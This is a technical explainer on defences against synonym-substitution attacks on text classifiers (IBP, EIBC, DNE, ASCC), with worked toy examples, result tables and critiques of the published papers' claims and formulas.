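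For larger $\delta$, the method stretches the hull by a factor of $\delta$ around the original text. The stretched hull covers every text with $\delta$ replacements, because such a text is the average of $\delta$ stretched corners. It also contains points that no attacker can reach. For example, with $\delta = 3$, the stretched corner for "superb" is $(0.7, 2.3)$, where the toy score is $-0.9$.

### Training a network to have tight bounds

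IBP proves almost nothing about an ordinary network. Jia and colleagues therefore include the bound in training and minimise

$$(1 - \kappa)\,L_{\text{clean}} + \kappa\,L_{\text{upper}}$$

where $L_{\text{upper}}$ is the largest loss compatible with the ranges, and $\kappa$ is its weight. This replaces the inner maximisation with an upper bound on it, and no search takes place. Training begins with the box shrunk to the original word and enlarges it gradually to full size. With a full-sized box from the start, certified accuracy was 5 points lower.

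Unlike a ball or a hull, a box depends on the direction of the axes. If one axis of the toy space pointed along $w$, the lowest score in the box would be exactly 0.70, the same as in the hull. Jia and colleagues let the network reshape the embeddings by passing each pretrained word vector through a trainable linear layer and a ReLU, and then draw the box around the results. Without this step, they could not get more than 52.2% certified accuracy from a convolutional network on their IMDB development set.

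The table shows test results for their convolutional network on IMDB, in percent. "Data augmentation" adds four randomly altered copies of every training review.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the Genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89 | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| Data augmentation | – | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| IBP | 81 | 75.0 | 74.2 |

The true robust accuracy, against the worst permitted combination of synonyms, lies between the last two columns. The attack gives an upper limit because a better attack might fool the model more often, and the certificate gives a lower limit because its bounds might be loose. For the IBP model the two limits are less than a percentage point apart, so the true accuracy is close to 75%. For the augmented model it could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%.

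Training for the guarantee lowered clean accuracy by 8 points. The IBP network reached only 86% accuracy on the clean reviews it was trained on, and making it deeper or wider did not help. Each pass through the data took two to four times as long as in ordinary training. Certifying 1,000 test reviews took 5 seconds, while running the Genetic attack on them took more than three hours.

### A proof and a failed search are different evidence

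DNE, ASCC and FreeLB all search for a point with high loss, but the loss at any point they find is only a lower bound on the worst loss in the region. IBP gives an upper bound, and if that bound is low, substituting synonyms from the list can't produce a high loss.

Huang and colleagues measured how misleading a search can be by trying every permitted change on short film-review sentences. They first tested typing errors, up to three per sentence. A model trained against HotFlip's attacks classified 74.9% of the sentences correctly when HotFlip attacked it, but accuracy fell to 25.8% when they tried all the possible typing errors, up to 1.4 million for one sentence. A model trained with IBP got 73.1% under both tests, though IBP training lowered clean accuracy from 79.0% to 74.2%.

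With up to three synonym replacements, the gap almost disappeared. The model trained against HotFlip scored 76.8% under attack and 74.6% in the exhaustive test. One error that HotFlip missed came from changing "fails loudly" to "fails aloud". The IBP model scored 76.5% in the exhaustive test, but its clean accuracy was 81.7%, compared with 85.0% for the HotFlip-trained model. No sentence in this experiment had more than 5,136 permitted versions, so a greedy search could cover them well. IMDB reviews have far too many versions to check exhaustively.

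### How the three regions compare in practice

Dong and colleagues trained the same two architectures with each region and attacked 1,000 IMDB reviews. They used Miyato's method for the ball (with a separate ball for each word), Jia's IBP training for the box, and ASCC for the hull. The numbers are accuracies in percent.

| Region | LSTM, clean | LSTM, Genetic | LSTM, PWWS | CNN, clean | CNN, Genetic | CNN, PWWS |
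|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 88.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 87.2 | 7.0 | 11.3 |
| Ball | 84.6 | 20.1 | 11.7 | 84.5 | 36.7 | 46.2 |
| Box | 76.8 | 64.7 | 59.6 | 81.0 | 75.0 | 69.5 |
| Hull | 82.5 | 79.0 | 77.1 | 81.7 | 78.2 | 76.2 |

The ball does much worse than the other two under attack, which fits the argument that it misses the synonyms. But Dong and colleagues tried only radii between 0.1 and 1, on normalised word vectors. A vector with 300 coordinates of variance 1 typically has a length of about 17, so even their largest ball was probably too small to contain many substitutes. The experiment shows that small balls don't protect against synonym replacement, but not how a ball large enough to contain the synonyms would perform.

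The hull's smaller size alone doesn't explain ASCC's lead over the box. IBP trains on an upper bound, while ASCC trains on points found by search and favours those near real words. When Dong and colleagues removed that preference and searched the plain hull, the convolutional network's accuracy was 75.1% under the Genetic attack and 61.6% under PWWS. The box did equally well under Genetic and 8 points better under PWWS. It also comes with a certificate, which ASCC can't provide.

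### EIBC pulls synonyms together

A different way to tighten the bounds is to move the words. Huang and colleagues had noticed that IBP could verify up to 33.2% more examples with counter-fitted embeddings, which place synonyms closer together. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, turned this into a training loss called EIBC (Embedding Interval Bound Constraint). For a word with embedding $v$ and a synonym set $S$, it is

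$$\Big\lVert \max_{v' \in S} |v - v'| \Big\rVert_1 \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \min\big(\lVert v - \tilde{v}_m \rVert_1,\ c\big) \;+\; c$$

The first term sums the largest distance to any synonym along each coordinate, so minimising it shrinks the box. The second term pushes the word away from $M$ other random words $\tilde{v}_m$ until they are a distance $c$ apart, which Wang and colleagues set to 10. Without it, chains of synonyms would draw "good" and "bad" together, as they did when Jia and colleagues tried to merge words.

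In the toy example, the first term for "great" is $0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0$. Moving "fine" and "superb" halfway towards "great" reduces this term to 0.5. The lowest score of any word (the true worst case) rises from 0.70 to 1.10, and the lowest score in the box (the bound) rises from 0.10 to 0.80, so the gap between them halves.

The theoretical justification is that a smaller input box lowers the upper bound on the widths of the final scores. A linear layer multiplies the widths by the absolute values of its weights, and an activation function multiplies them by at most a constant, which is 1 for ReLU. The widths of the final scores are therefore at most a matrix times the widths of the input box. That matrix is fixed for a given set of weights, but training changes the weights. Wang and colleagues found that after EIBC had prepared the embeddings, one pass of ordinary training gave 72.4% certified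 accuracy on IMDB, but further ordinary training reduced it.

Combining EIBC with IBP training worked best. With a convolutional network, it raised certified accuracy over IBP alone from 76.7% to 84.8% on IMDB, from 88.7% to 93.7% on Yelp reviews and from 69.2% to 77.0% on SST-2, in half as many passes through the data. Under the Genetic attack, the combined model classified 86.1% of IMDB reviews correctly, close to its certified accuracy. The plain IBP model scored 74.9% under that attack, below its certified 76.7%. Accuracy under attack cannot fall below certified accuracy on the same reviews, but the attack was run on a random sample of 1,000, for which sampling error is about 1.4 points, so chance can account for the difference.

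EIBC also helped when the defender's synonym list was incomplete. Wang and colleagues trained on part of each synonym set and certified against all of it. Plain IBP's accuracy fell quickly as they removed synonyms, while EIBC with ordinary training kept its accuracy fairly stable. They could not extend the combination of EIBC and IBP to BERT because the bounds through attention layers are too loose.

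### Certificates since 2025

Researchers are still trying to certify that no combination of synonym substitutions changes a model's prediction. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and *S-GBT* (2026) both attempt this, treating a word's nearest neighbours within a fixed distance as its synonyms.

The choice between box and hull also arises in a more general setting. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (2025) considers attackers who may change only a limited number of input entries. A box around all such inputs does not account for this limit, as Huang and colleagues had argued for text. The convex hull is the part of the box that lies inside a second, diamond-like shape. Computing bounds over the hull made an existing verifier 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest benchmarks.

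For large language models, *CluCERT* (2025) avoids bounds inside the network altogether. It uses randomised smoothing, which classifies many random parts of a text and averages the results. Suppose that each part keeps $s$ of the text's $n$ words, and that an attacker changes at most $d$ words. The chance that a part contains none of the changed words is at least

$$\binom{n-d}{s} \Big/ \binom{n}{s}$$

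The classifier gives the same answer before and after the attack for any part that contains none of the changed words, so the attack can change the average only through the other parts. If the text has 50 words, each part keeps 5, and the attack changes two, the chance that a part contains neither changed word is 0.81. The attack can therefore lower a class's average by at most 0.19, so a class with an average of 0.70 keeps at least 0.51 and remains the majority. *CluCERT* refines this bound with a factor for how stable predictions are under changes that preserve meaning.

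The basic argument works for a network of any depth, but only against a few replacements. If the attacker changes ten of the 50 words, the chance falls to 0.31, and even a unanimous vote no longer proves anything. IBP covers an attacker who replaces every word, but only if the network is shallow enough for the bounds to stay tight.

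## How does DNE train on points sampled from the hull?

Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE) trains a classifier on random mixtures of synonyms. It replaces every word of a training text with a point inside a convex hull of synonyms, then uses gradients to move these points toward higher loss. Because DNE computes no bounds, it works with any network, including BERT.

Zhou and colleagues train and run the classifier as follows:

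1. For each word in a text, collect its synonyms and the synonyms of those synonyms. Draw a random weight for each of these words from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces non-negative weights that sum to one.
2. Average the words' embeddings with these weights. The averages at all positions form a virtual sentence.
3. Take three gradient steps on the logarithms of the weights, each of which lowers the probability of the correct label.
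4. Train the classifier on the virtual sentences from every step of the search, with the label of the original text.
5. At test time, make 16 random copies of the text in the same way, but mix each word only with its direct synonyms. Combine the classifier's 16 predictions.

DNE uses the synonym lists of the Genetic attack, as Jia and colleagues did in their experiments, so the defender knows which replacements to expect.

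### What the Dirichlet parameter controls

The Dirichlet distribution has one positive parameter $\alpha_j$ for each word. On average, word $j$ receives the weight

$$\mathbb{E}[\beta_j] = \frac{\alpha_j}{\alpha_0}, \qquad \alpha_0 = \sum_k \alpha_k$$

Zhou and colleagues call a word's direct synonyms one-hop neighbours and the synonyms of those synonyms two-hop neighbours. Their main experiments use $\alpha = 1.0$ for the original word and its one-hop neighbours, and 0.5 for two-hop neighbours. With five one-hop words, counting the original, and ten two-hop words, $\alpha_0 = 5 \cdot 1.0 + 10 \cdot 0.5 = 10$, so each one-hop word has an expected weight of 0.10 and each two-hop word 0.05. On average, the original word makes up only a tenth of the mixture, while the two-hop words together make up half.

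The two-hop share can be even larger. A word with eight synonyms has nine one-hop words, counting itself, and up to 64 two-hop words. At that extreme, the two-hop words have 78% of the expected weight and the original word has 2.4%. Halving the parameter reduces the weight of each two-hop word, but their combined weight can still be large because there are so many of them.

Multiplying every $\alpha_j$ by the same number leaves these averages unchanged but changes the individual draws. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues describe the two extremes in an earlier version of the same work, *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020). As the parameters approach zero, each draw puts all the weight on a single word, and as they approach infinity, each draw becomes the plain average of all the words.

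The expected sum of the squared weights measures where a setting falls between these extremes:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j \beta_j^2\Big] = \frac{\sum_j \alpha_j(\alpha_j + 1)}{\alpha_0(\alpha_0 + 1)}$$

The sum of the squared weights is 1 if one word has all the weight and $1/m$ if $m$ words share it equally. For the 15 words above, parameters of 1.0 and 0.5 give a sum of 0.16, so a typical draw resembles an even mixture of about six words and lies well inside the hull. Parameters of 0.1 and 0.05 give 0.54, so a typical draw resembles an even mixture of about two words and lies much closer to a real replacement.

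Zhou and colleagues tried several settings with a convolutional network on IMDB. In the table, $\lambda$ is the ratio of a two-hop word's parameter to a one-hop word's, and the results are percentage accuracies on validation reviews.

| One-hop $\alpha$ | $\lambda$ | Clean | PWWS | Genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 86.2 | 79.0 | 68.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 86.2 | 81.4 | 75.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 84.8 | 82.2 | 76.4 |
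| 1.0 | 0.02 | 85.6 | 78.8 | 75.6 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 85.1 | 80.4 | 77.8 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 81.6 | 78.6 | 78.2 |

Larger values of either parameter improve accuracy under the Genetic attack and usually lower it on clean text. Zhou and colleagues also conclude that two-hop words need less weight than one-hop words, but their results don't show that equal treatment is harmful in itself. Clean accuracy was 82.4% when every word had a parameter of 1.0, compared with 86.2% in a setting whose one-hop parameter was only 0.1. When the one-hop parameter stayed at 1.0, halving the two-hop parameter gave 81.6%, slightly worse than equal treatment. The drop from 86.2% therefore seems to come from mixing more words together.

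### Why the hull includes synonyms of synonyms

At test time, an attacker may already have changed the text, and the classifier cannot recover the original word. If the attacker has replaced "great" with "superb", DNE mixes "superb" with its synonyms, some of which are not synonyms of "great".

This can cause an error in the two-input classifier from the earlier sections, with $w = (2, -1)$. The scores of "great", "fine" and "superb" are 1.5, 0.8 and 0.7, all positive. Suppose the synonyms of "superb" are "great" and "magnificent", and "magnificent" has the embedding $(0.6, 1.6)$ and a score of $-0.4$. The attacker can't replace "great" with "magnificent", because neither is on the other's synonym list. But after the attacker swaps "great" for "superb", DNE may draw a mixture of 80% "magnificent" and 10% each of the other two words, which has a score of $-0.10$. The classifier then classifies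 the review as negative, and training on the hull of "great" would never have included a point like this one.

Zhou and colleagues therefore train on a larger hull that contains the synonyms of all the synonyms. In the example, it includes "magnificent", so the classifier learns to classify that region as positive too. It also contains the whole hull around any word the attacker can choose.

Sampling from the larger hull makes the labels less reliable. DNE's stated assumption is that points in the hull of a word and its direct synonyms keep the meaning of the text, but training also gives the original label to points in the larger hull, which includes synonyms of synonyms. Stopping at two hops is much safer than allowing unlimited chains, which connected "good" to "bad" when Jia and colleagues tried them. But a synonym of a synonym may still differ enough from the original word to change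 the label.

### Searching without leaving the hull

Training on random mixtures alone has a simple justification. Let $\tilde{x}$ be a random virtual sentence. Training should raise the average probability that the classifier gives to the correct label $y$ over such sentences. Because the logarithm is concave,

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\big[p(y \mid \tilde{x})\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\big[\log p(y \mid \tilde{x})\big]$$

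so lowering the ordinary cross-entropy on sampled sentences raises a lower limit on the left-hand side. The average can be high, though, even if the classifier fails at a few points that a random draw rarely reaches. An attacker looks for exactly those points, so DNE adds a search.

The search starts from the random weights $\beta$ and updates their logarithms, $\eta_j = \log \beta_j$. The softmax function turns any vector $\eta$ back into non-negative weights that sum to one. Every step therefore stays inside the hull, so DNE does not need PGD's projection step.

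Both versions of the work print the update as

$$\eta \leftarrow \eta - \epsilon \left\lVert \frac{\partial \log p(\tilde{x}, y)}{\partial \eta} \right\rVert_2$$

where $\epsilon$ is the step size. This can't be the intended formula. The norm is a single number, so the update subtracts the same amount from every log-weight, and the softmax cancels it. The weights would never change. If the software followed this formula, removing the search would also have had little effect, but it cost up to 34.6 points of accuracy in the authors' experiments.

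The intended step must use the gradient itself, probably divided by its norm as in FreeLB:

$$\eta \leftarrow \eta - \epsilon\, \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert_2}, \qquad h_j = \frac{\partial \log p(\tilde{x}, y)}{\partial \eta_j} = \beta_j\,(v_j - u)\cdot g$$

Here $v_j$ is the embedding of word $j$, $u$ is the current mixture, and $g$ is the gradient of the log-probability at $u$. The factor $(v_j - u)\cdot g$ estimates whether moving towards word $j$ would make the correct label more or less likely. Words that would make the label less likely gain weight.

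The published step size is 10, and its effect depends heavily on whether the step divides by the norm. Suppose the search in the toy classifier begins with a mixture of 50% "great", 30% "fine" and 20% "superb", which scores 1.13.

| Step | Score with the plain gradient | Score with the normalised gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

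With normalised steps, the search removes almost all the weight on "great" in one step and reaches "superb", the worst point of the hull, in two. Plain steps get only part of the way. In a long review, the plain gradient at each word is usually much smaller than in this example, so three plain steps might hardly move the weights. The normalised version is therefore more plausible, although such large steps can also skip high-loss points between words.

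Another problem is that the factor $\beta_j$ gives a word with almost no weight almost no gradient. A search that starts close to one word therefore has difficulty finding another, which is a disadvantage of small Dirichlet parameters.

It may also explain part of the result when Zhou and colleagues replaced the random mixtures with single words drawn from the two-hop list and kept the same adversarial training. Accuracy under the Genetic attack was 54.6%, compared with 78.2% for mixtures drawn with all parameters at 1.0. They use this difference to argue for sampling from the interior of the hull. But a search that starts exactly at a word has zero gradient in every log-weight, so it may not have moved at all.

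### Moving synonyms together

A virtual word depends on every embedding in its mixture, and so a training update changes all of them. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the mixture $u = \sum_j \beta_j v_j$, the gradient for word $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j} = \beta_j\, G$$

The update moves all the words in the same direction, by distances proportional to their weights. Ordinary adversarial training represents the virtual word as the original embedding plus a perturbation, $x_i + \Delta$, and treats $\Delta$ as a constant, so the update moves only the original word, not its synonyms.

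Training on the mixture of 50% "great", 30% "fine" and 20% "superb" moves all three embeddings along $w$, towards a higher score, with "great" moving the furthest. Other samples give more weight to "fine" or "superb", so over many updates the one-hop words move by similar amounts and the hull shifts roughly as a whole. If only "great" moved, it would move away from its synonyms, and the attacker's replacements would end up further from the word the classifier was trained on.

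Zhou and colleagues consider joint updating crucial to DNE's robustness. They suggest that certified defences keep their word vectors fixed because separate updates cause distortion, but fixed vectors can't adapt to the task. This description only partly fits the defence by Jia and colleagues, which fixes the pretrained vectors but trains a layer to transform them before the box is drawn.

### Sixteen copies at test time

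To classify a text, DNE draws 16 virtual copies of it from the smaller hulls, each built only from a word and its direct synonyms, and runs the classifier on every copy.

This weakens the effect of a swap. If "superb" has eight synonyms and all nine words have a parameter of 1.0, "superb" has an expected weight of 11% in a copy. The rest of the mixture comes from its synonyms. If most of them are also synonyms of "great", the copies are similar whichever of the two words the text contains.

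The final prediction is a weighted average of the class probabilities from the 16 copies. A copy whose most likely class is $y$ has the weight

$$\sum_{c \ne y} (p_y - p_c)^3$$

so confident copies count for far more. With two classes, a copy with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has a weight of $0.8^3 = 0.512$, and one with 0.6 and 0.4 has a weight of $0.2^3 = 0.008$. A single copy that is 90% sure of "negative" therefore outweighs fifteen that are 60% sure of "positive", and the combined probability of "positive" is about 20%. This differs from the majority vote by which Zhou and colleagues define the classifier in theory. It also makes each prediction about 16 times as expensive as an ordinary one.

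### Results on reviews, news and sentence pairs

Zhou and colleagues compared DNE with three defences: training on texts with adversarial word substitutions, IBP, and a baseline of their own called random replacement. Random replacement swaps every word for a random synonym during training and averages the model's predictions on 16 such copies at test time. It is a simplified version of SAFER, a certified defence that uses 5,000 copies.

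They attacked 1,000 test examples from each data set. The Genetic attack in the table omits the language-model filter, which removes an average of 65% of the candidate words, so this version has far more replacements available. The numbers are percent accuracy on IMDB.

| Training | Bag of words, clean | Genetic | CNN, clean | Genetic | LSTM, clean | Genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.2 | 0.0 | 89.9 | 0.1 | 89.6 | 0.2 |
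| Substituted text | 86.4 | 77.2 | 87.0 | 72.0 | 85.6 | 32.0 |
| IBP | 79.6 | 66.9 | 79.6 | 70.9 | 76.8 | 64.3 |
| Random replacement | 87.8 | 33.7 | 87.7 | 39.9 | 88.5 | 35.5 |
| DNE | 84.5 | 79.0 | 84.4 | 77.8 | 87.5 | 82.8 |

The attack lowers the accuracy of an LSTM trained with DNE by less than five points, while an LSTM trained on substituted text loses more than half of its correct answers. DNE's lead over training on substituted text is largest with the LSTM, at 50.8 points. It is 5.8 points with the convolutional network and 1.8 with the bag-of-words model, which averages the embeddings and ignores word order. Each accuracy was measured on 1,000 reviews and has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the 1.8-point lead could easily be chance.

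In the 2021 version of their paper, Zhou and colleagues write that DNE outperforms substituted-text training and IBP on clean reviews. Their table shows DNE beating IBP with all three models, but scoring about two points below substituted-text training with the bag-of-words model and almost three below with the convolutional network. The claim fits the results in their 2020 version, where DNE's clean accuracy was 86.6%, 87.9% and 88.2% for the three models. The 2021 text and table also differ on the LSTM under the Genetic attack. The text gives 82.2% for DNE and 8.1% for random replacement, while the table has 82.8% and 35.5%. The 8.1% also comes from the 2020 version.

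Between the two versions, the Dirichlet parameters on IMDB changed from 0.1 with a ratio of 0.1 to 1.0 with a ratio of 0.5. With the second setting, all three models had lower clean accuracy and higher accuracy under the Genetic attack, which fits the trade-off in the parameter experiments. Other details must have differed too, because the results for ordinary training and random replacement also changed. Under PWWS, the accuracy of the convolutional network with random replacement rose from 27.2% to 75.0%, and such a large change between versions makes this baseline a weak standard of comparison.

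The attacks did less damage to every method on AG News than on the reviews, probably because AG News articles average 43 words and the reviews average 255. DNE's LSTM scored 92.0% on clean articles and 89.4% under the Genetic attack. Under the same attack, the other defences scored 78.8% (substituted text), 77.9% (IBP) and 51.9% (random replacement).

The test on BERT, a large pretrained model, used SNLI. DNE scored 90.1% on clean pairs and 62.7% under the Genetic attack, compared with 89.4% and 58.2% for training on substituted text. The difference under attack is about two standard errors. Random replacement fell to 27.0% under attack. There is no IBP result because Zhou and colleagues considered it an open question whether the method applies to BERT. With the bag-of-words model, where IBP does apply, it scored 79.3% on clean pairs and 71.0% under attack, nearly the same as DNE's 79.8%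 and 71.5%.

### Which parts matter

Zhou and colleagues removed one part of DNE at a time, again with a convolutional network on IMDB validation reviews. The full method scored 86.2% on clean text, 81.4% under PWWS and 75.4% under the Genetic attack. The table gives the change from these scores in percentage points.

| Removed part | Clean | PWWS | Genetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop words | −0.1 | −14.2 | −45.0 |
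| Gradient search | +1.6 | −7.8 | −34.6 |
| Joint updating | 0.0 | −4.2 | −12.8 |
| Averaging over 16 copies | −0.4 | −1.8 | −9.4 |

The full method's scores match those for a one-hop parameter of 0.1 and a ratio of 0.1, and the 2020 version contains the same ablation. The ablation results therefore apply to that earlier setting, although the 2021 text gives 1.0 and 0.5 for all its experiments. With these larger values, random draws cover more of the hull, so the search might matter less.

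The search makes a large difference because the effects of random replacements in a long text mostly cancel out, like random noise, while an attacker can choose replacements whose effects add up. A model can therefore be accurate on nearly all random mixtures and still fail against the Genetic attack, as models trained with random replacement do.

Under the rules of Jia and colleagues, which Zhou and colleagues mainly follow, an attacker may only use direct synonyms of the original word, and the smaller hull already contains those. DNE needs the two-hop words mostly because it mixes in the synonyms of whatever word it receives. ASCC trains on the smaller hull and withstands the Genetic attack about as well with a convolutional network, although in a different experiment. The ablation can't show how much of the 45-point loss comes from DNE's own sampling, because it didn't include a model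 trained on the smaller hull and tested on unmixed embeddings. Even the version without averaging used one random copy.

Joint updating, which Zhou and colleagues call crucial, contributes the third most to robustness. Removing it lowers robust accuracy by 12.8 points but leaves clean accuracy unchanged.

### Robust "with high probability"

Zhou and colleagues claim that minimising the error at the points found by the search lets them "guarantee with high probability" that the model is robust everywhere in the hull. They give no probability or theorem to support this, and a low training loss does not guarantee a low loss on new texts. Elsewhere they acknowledge that DNE, unlike IBP, has no certified lower bound.

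The IBP-trained LSTM of Jia and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 63.0%, close to its 64.7% accuracy under the Genetic attack with the language-model filter. DNE's LSTM scored 84.3% under the filtered attack, but there is no certified limit on how far a stronger attack could lower that score.

Averaging random copies resembles randomised smoothing, which does provide certificates, but DNE's sampling doesn't fit the usual argument for them. That argument requires that many of the random copies could have come from either the original text or the attacked text. With 300-dimensional embeddings and a few dozen words, the hulls around "great" and "superb" almost always meet only in the hull of the words they have in common, although in two dimensions they can share a large area. A random mixture that gives some weight to every word in its own set never lands in that common hull, so the two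 sampling distributions have zero overlap.

Sixteen copies would also be too few for a strong certificate. Even if all 16 gave the same answer, that would show with 95% confidence only that at least 83% of all possible copies agree.

### Does the randomness mislead the attacks?

DNE's random copies make the class probabilities for the same text vary between queries, so an attack that relies on those probabilities may choose a poor replacement by chance. Accuracy under attack then rises, even though harmful replacements still exist.

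Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, built a defence on this effect alone. Their method, AdvFooler, adds Gaussian noise to the input of every layer at test time and requires no training. They show that, for small noise, the importance score an attacker calculates for each word becomes a random variable centred on its true value, with a spread that grows with the noise. They report nearly the best robustness among published defences on two data sets. So a model can look much more robust under query-based attacks without having learned anything new about synonyms.

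The way an ensemble combines its copies can have a similar effect. Li and colleagues tested SAFER against TextFooler on AG News. Accuracy under attack was 31.8% when they averaged the copies' scores and 78.6% when they counted votes, while clean accuracy was 94.3% in both cases. A small change in the text often leaves every vote the same, so the attack gets no signal about which changes help. Li and colleagues recommend averaging scores for fair comparisons. DNE averages probabilities, which preserves some of that signal, but its weights favour confident copies and so bring the result closer to a vote.

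Zhou and colleagues' random-replacement baseline suggests that randomness explains only part of DNE's result. The baseline also averages 16 random copies, and its LSTM kept 71.5% accuracy on IMDB under PWWS but only 35.5% under the Genetic attack. PWWS ranks the words once and never revises its choices, so noise in that ranking can make the attack fail. The Genetic attack selects among many variants over many generations and seems to handle noise better. DNE's 82.8% under the Genetic attack is therefore more convincing evidence of robustness than its 84.0% under PWWS.

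The ablation is harder to interpret. Under the Genetic attack, a single copy did 9.4 points worse than 16. A single copy gives noisier answers, so it should have done better if DNE's main defence were confusing the attacker. But noise also helps an attack that stops at the first wrong answer, since each query is another chance for a random draw to cause an error.

A stronger test would use an attack that, unlike PWWS and the Genetic attack, averages the model's outputs over many submissions of each candidate text or uses gradients averaged over many random copies.

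## How does ASCC search the hull without drifting far from real words?

ASCC (Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination) penalizes the search for mixing many words at once. Dong and colleagues use the hull of a word and its direct synonyms, without the synonyms of synonyms that DNE adds. At test time the classifier runs once on the unmodified text, with no random copies.

Each batch goes through three stages in training:

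1. Give every word in each synonym set a free variable, which can be any real number. A softmax turns the variables at each position into weights, and the weighted average of the embeddings is the virtual word.
2. Take ten steps with Adam, a gradient method that adapts the step size for each variable. The steps raise the loss and push the weights towards a single word.
3. Fix the weights and update the model so that it classifies the clean text correctly and gives a similar output for the virtual text.

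As in DNE, the softmax keeps the search inside the hull without a projection.

### What the search maximises and what training minimises

Let $\eta_{ij}$ be the free variable for synonym $j$ at position $i$, and $v_{ij}$ the embedding of that synonym. The virtual text $U$ consists of the vectors

$$u_i = \sum_j \lambda_{ij} v_{ij}, \qquad \lambda_{ij} = \frac{e^{\eta_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{\eta_{ik}}}$$

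The search looks for

$$\max_{\eta}\; L\big(f_\theta(U), y\big) - \alpha\,\mathrm{Ent}(\lambda)$$

where $L$ is the classification loss and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. $\mathrm{Ent}$ is the entropy of the weights, which for one position is $-\sum_j \lambda_j \log \lambda_j$. For a longer text, the term combines the entropies of all positions. The entropy is zero if one word has all the weight, and it reaches its maximum, $\log m$, if $m$ words share the weight equally. Counting the words with nonzero weight would be a more direct measure of sparsity, but the count has no useful gradient, and a softmax never produces an exact zero.

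Training then minimises a different function:

$$\min_\theta\; L\big(f_\theta(X), y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[f_\theta(X)\,\big\Vert\, f_\theta(U)\big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean embeddings $X$. The KL term, weighted by $\beta$, measures how much the output changes, as in VAT.

The entropy, its weight $\alpha$ and Adam's settings affect only the search. The mixture weights are constants when the model's parameters $\theta$ are updated, so the entropy has no gradient with respect to $\theta$ and influences the model only through the choice of virtual text. The clean loss and $\beta$ affect only the update.

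### One step with three synonyms

The toy classifier from the earlier sections gives "great", "fine" and "superb" scores of 1.5, 0.8 and 0.7. If the search starts with equal weights, the mixture has a score of 1.0, the probability of "positive" is 0.731, and the entropy of the weights is $\log 3 = 1.10$.

With cross-entropy as the loss, the gradient for each free variable is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \eta_j} = -(1-p)\,\lambda_j\,(s_j - \bar{s})$$

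where $s_j$ is the score of word $j$ and $\bar{s}$ the score of the mixture. For "great" this is $-0.269 \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} \cdot 0.5 = -0.045$. For "fine" and "superb" it is 0.018 and 0.027. A plain gradient step of size 10 changes the three variables by $-0.45$, $0.18$ and $0.27$, and the softmax turns them into weights of 0.20, 0.38 and 0.42. The score falls to 0.90 and the entropy to 1.06.

The entropy penalty contributed nothing to this step. Its part of the gradient is

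$$-\alpha\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{Ent}}{\partial \eta_j} = \alpha\,\lambda_j\,\big(\log \lambda_j + \mathrm{Ent}\big)$$

which is zero when all weights are equal. Once they differ, the penalty favours every word whose weight is above $e^{-\mathrm{Ent}}$ and works against the rest. After the first step this threshold is 0.35, so "fine" and "superb" both gain at the expense of "great". The table shows the second step with three strengths of penalty.

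| | "great" | "fine" | "superb" | Score | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| After step 1 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 1.06 |
| After step 2, $\alpha = 0$ | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| After step 2, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| After step 2, $\alpha = 10$ | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.07 |

All three versions move toward "superb", the worst word, and the penalty speeds this up. Adam would also move faster than these plain steps. Its first step changes every variable by about the same amount, regardless of the gradient's size, so with a step size of 10 it would immediately remove "great" from the mixture and leave the other two words with half the weight each.

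### The penalty rules out some false alarms

The penalty matters more when the loss peaks between words. The small ReLU network in the section on regions had a score of 1 at each of two synonyms and $-0.5$ halfway between them. Without a penalty, the search moves toward the midpoint, where the loss is 0.97, compared with 0.31 at either word. The midpoint has an entropy of $\log 2 = 0.69$. If $\alpha$ is above $(0.97 - 0.31)/0.69$, or about 0.95, the penalized loss is higher at both words than at the midpoint, and the search does best to end at a word.

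This doesn't weaken the protection in principle. Real words have zero entropy, so the penalty leaves their loss unchanged, and everywhere else it can only subtract. With $\mathcal{W}$ for the combinations of real words and $\mathcal{H}$ for the hulls, as before,

$$\max_{\mathcal{W}} L \;\le\; \max_{\mathcal{H}}\,\big(L - \alpha\,\mathrm{Ent}\big) \;\le\; \max_{\mathcal{H}} L$$

A perfect search would therefore still find a point whose loss is at least as high as that of the worst permitted text. As $\alpha$ grows, the middle quantity approaches the left one, which is the loss an attacker can actually cause.

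But ten gradient steps don't search the hull perfectly, and the penalty makes the search harder because it strengthens whichever words already have the most weight, regardless of the loss. Suppose the toy search starts from 50% "great", 30% "fine" and 20% "superb", with a score of 1.13. The loss gradient moves weight away from "great", but the penalty moves weight toward it and has the larger effect once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.27. With $\alpha = 1$, one step of size 10 puts 85% of the weight on "great" and raises the score to 1.39, so the search is moving back toward the original word instead of toward an attack.

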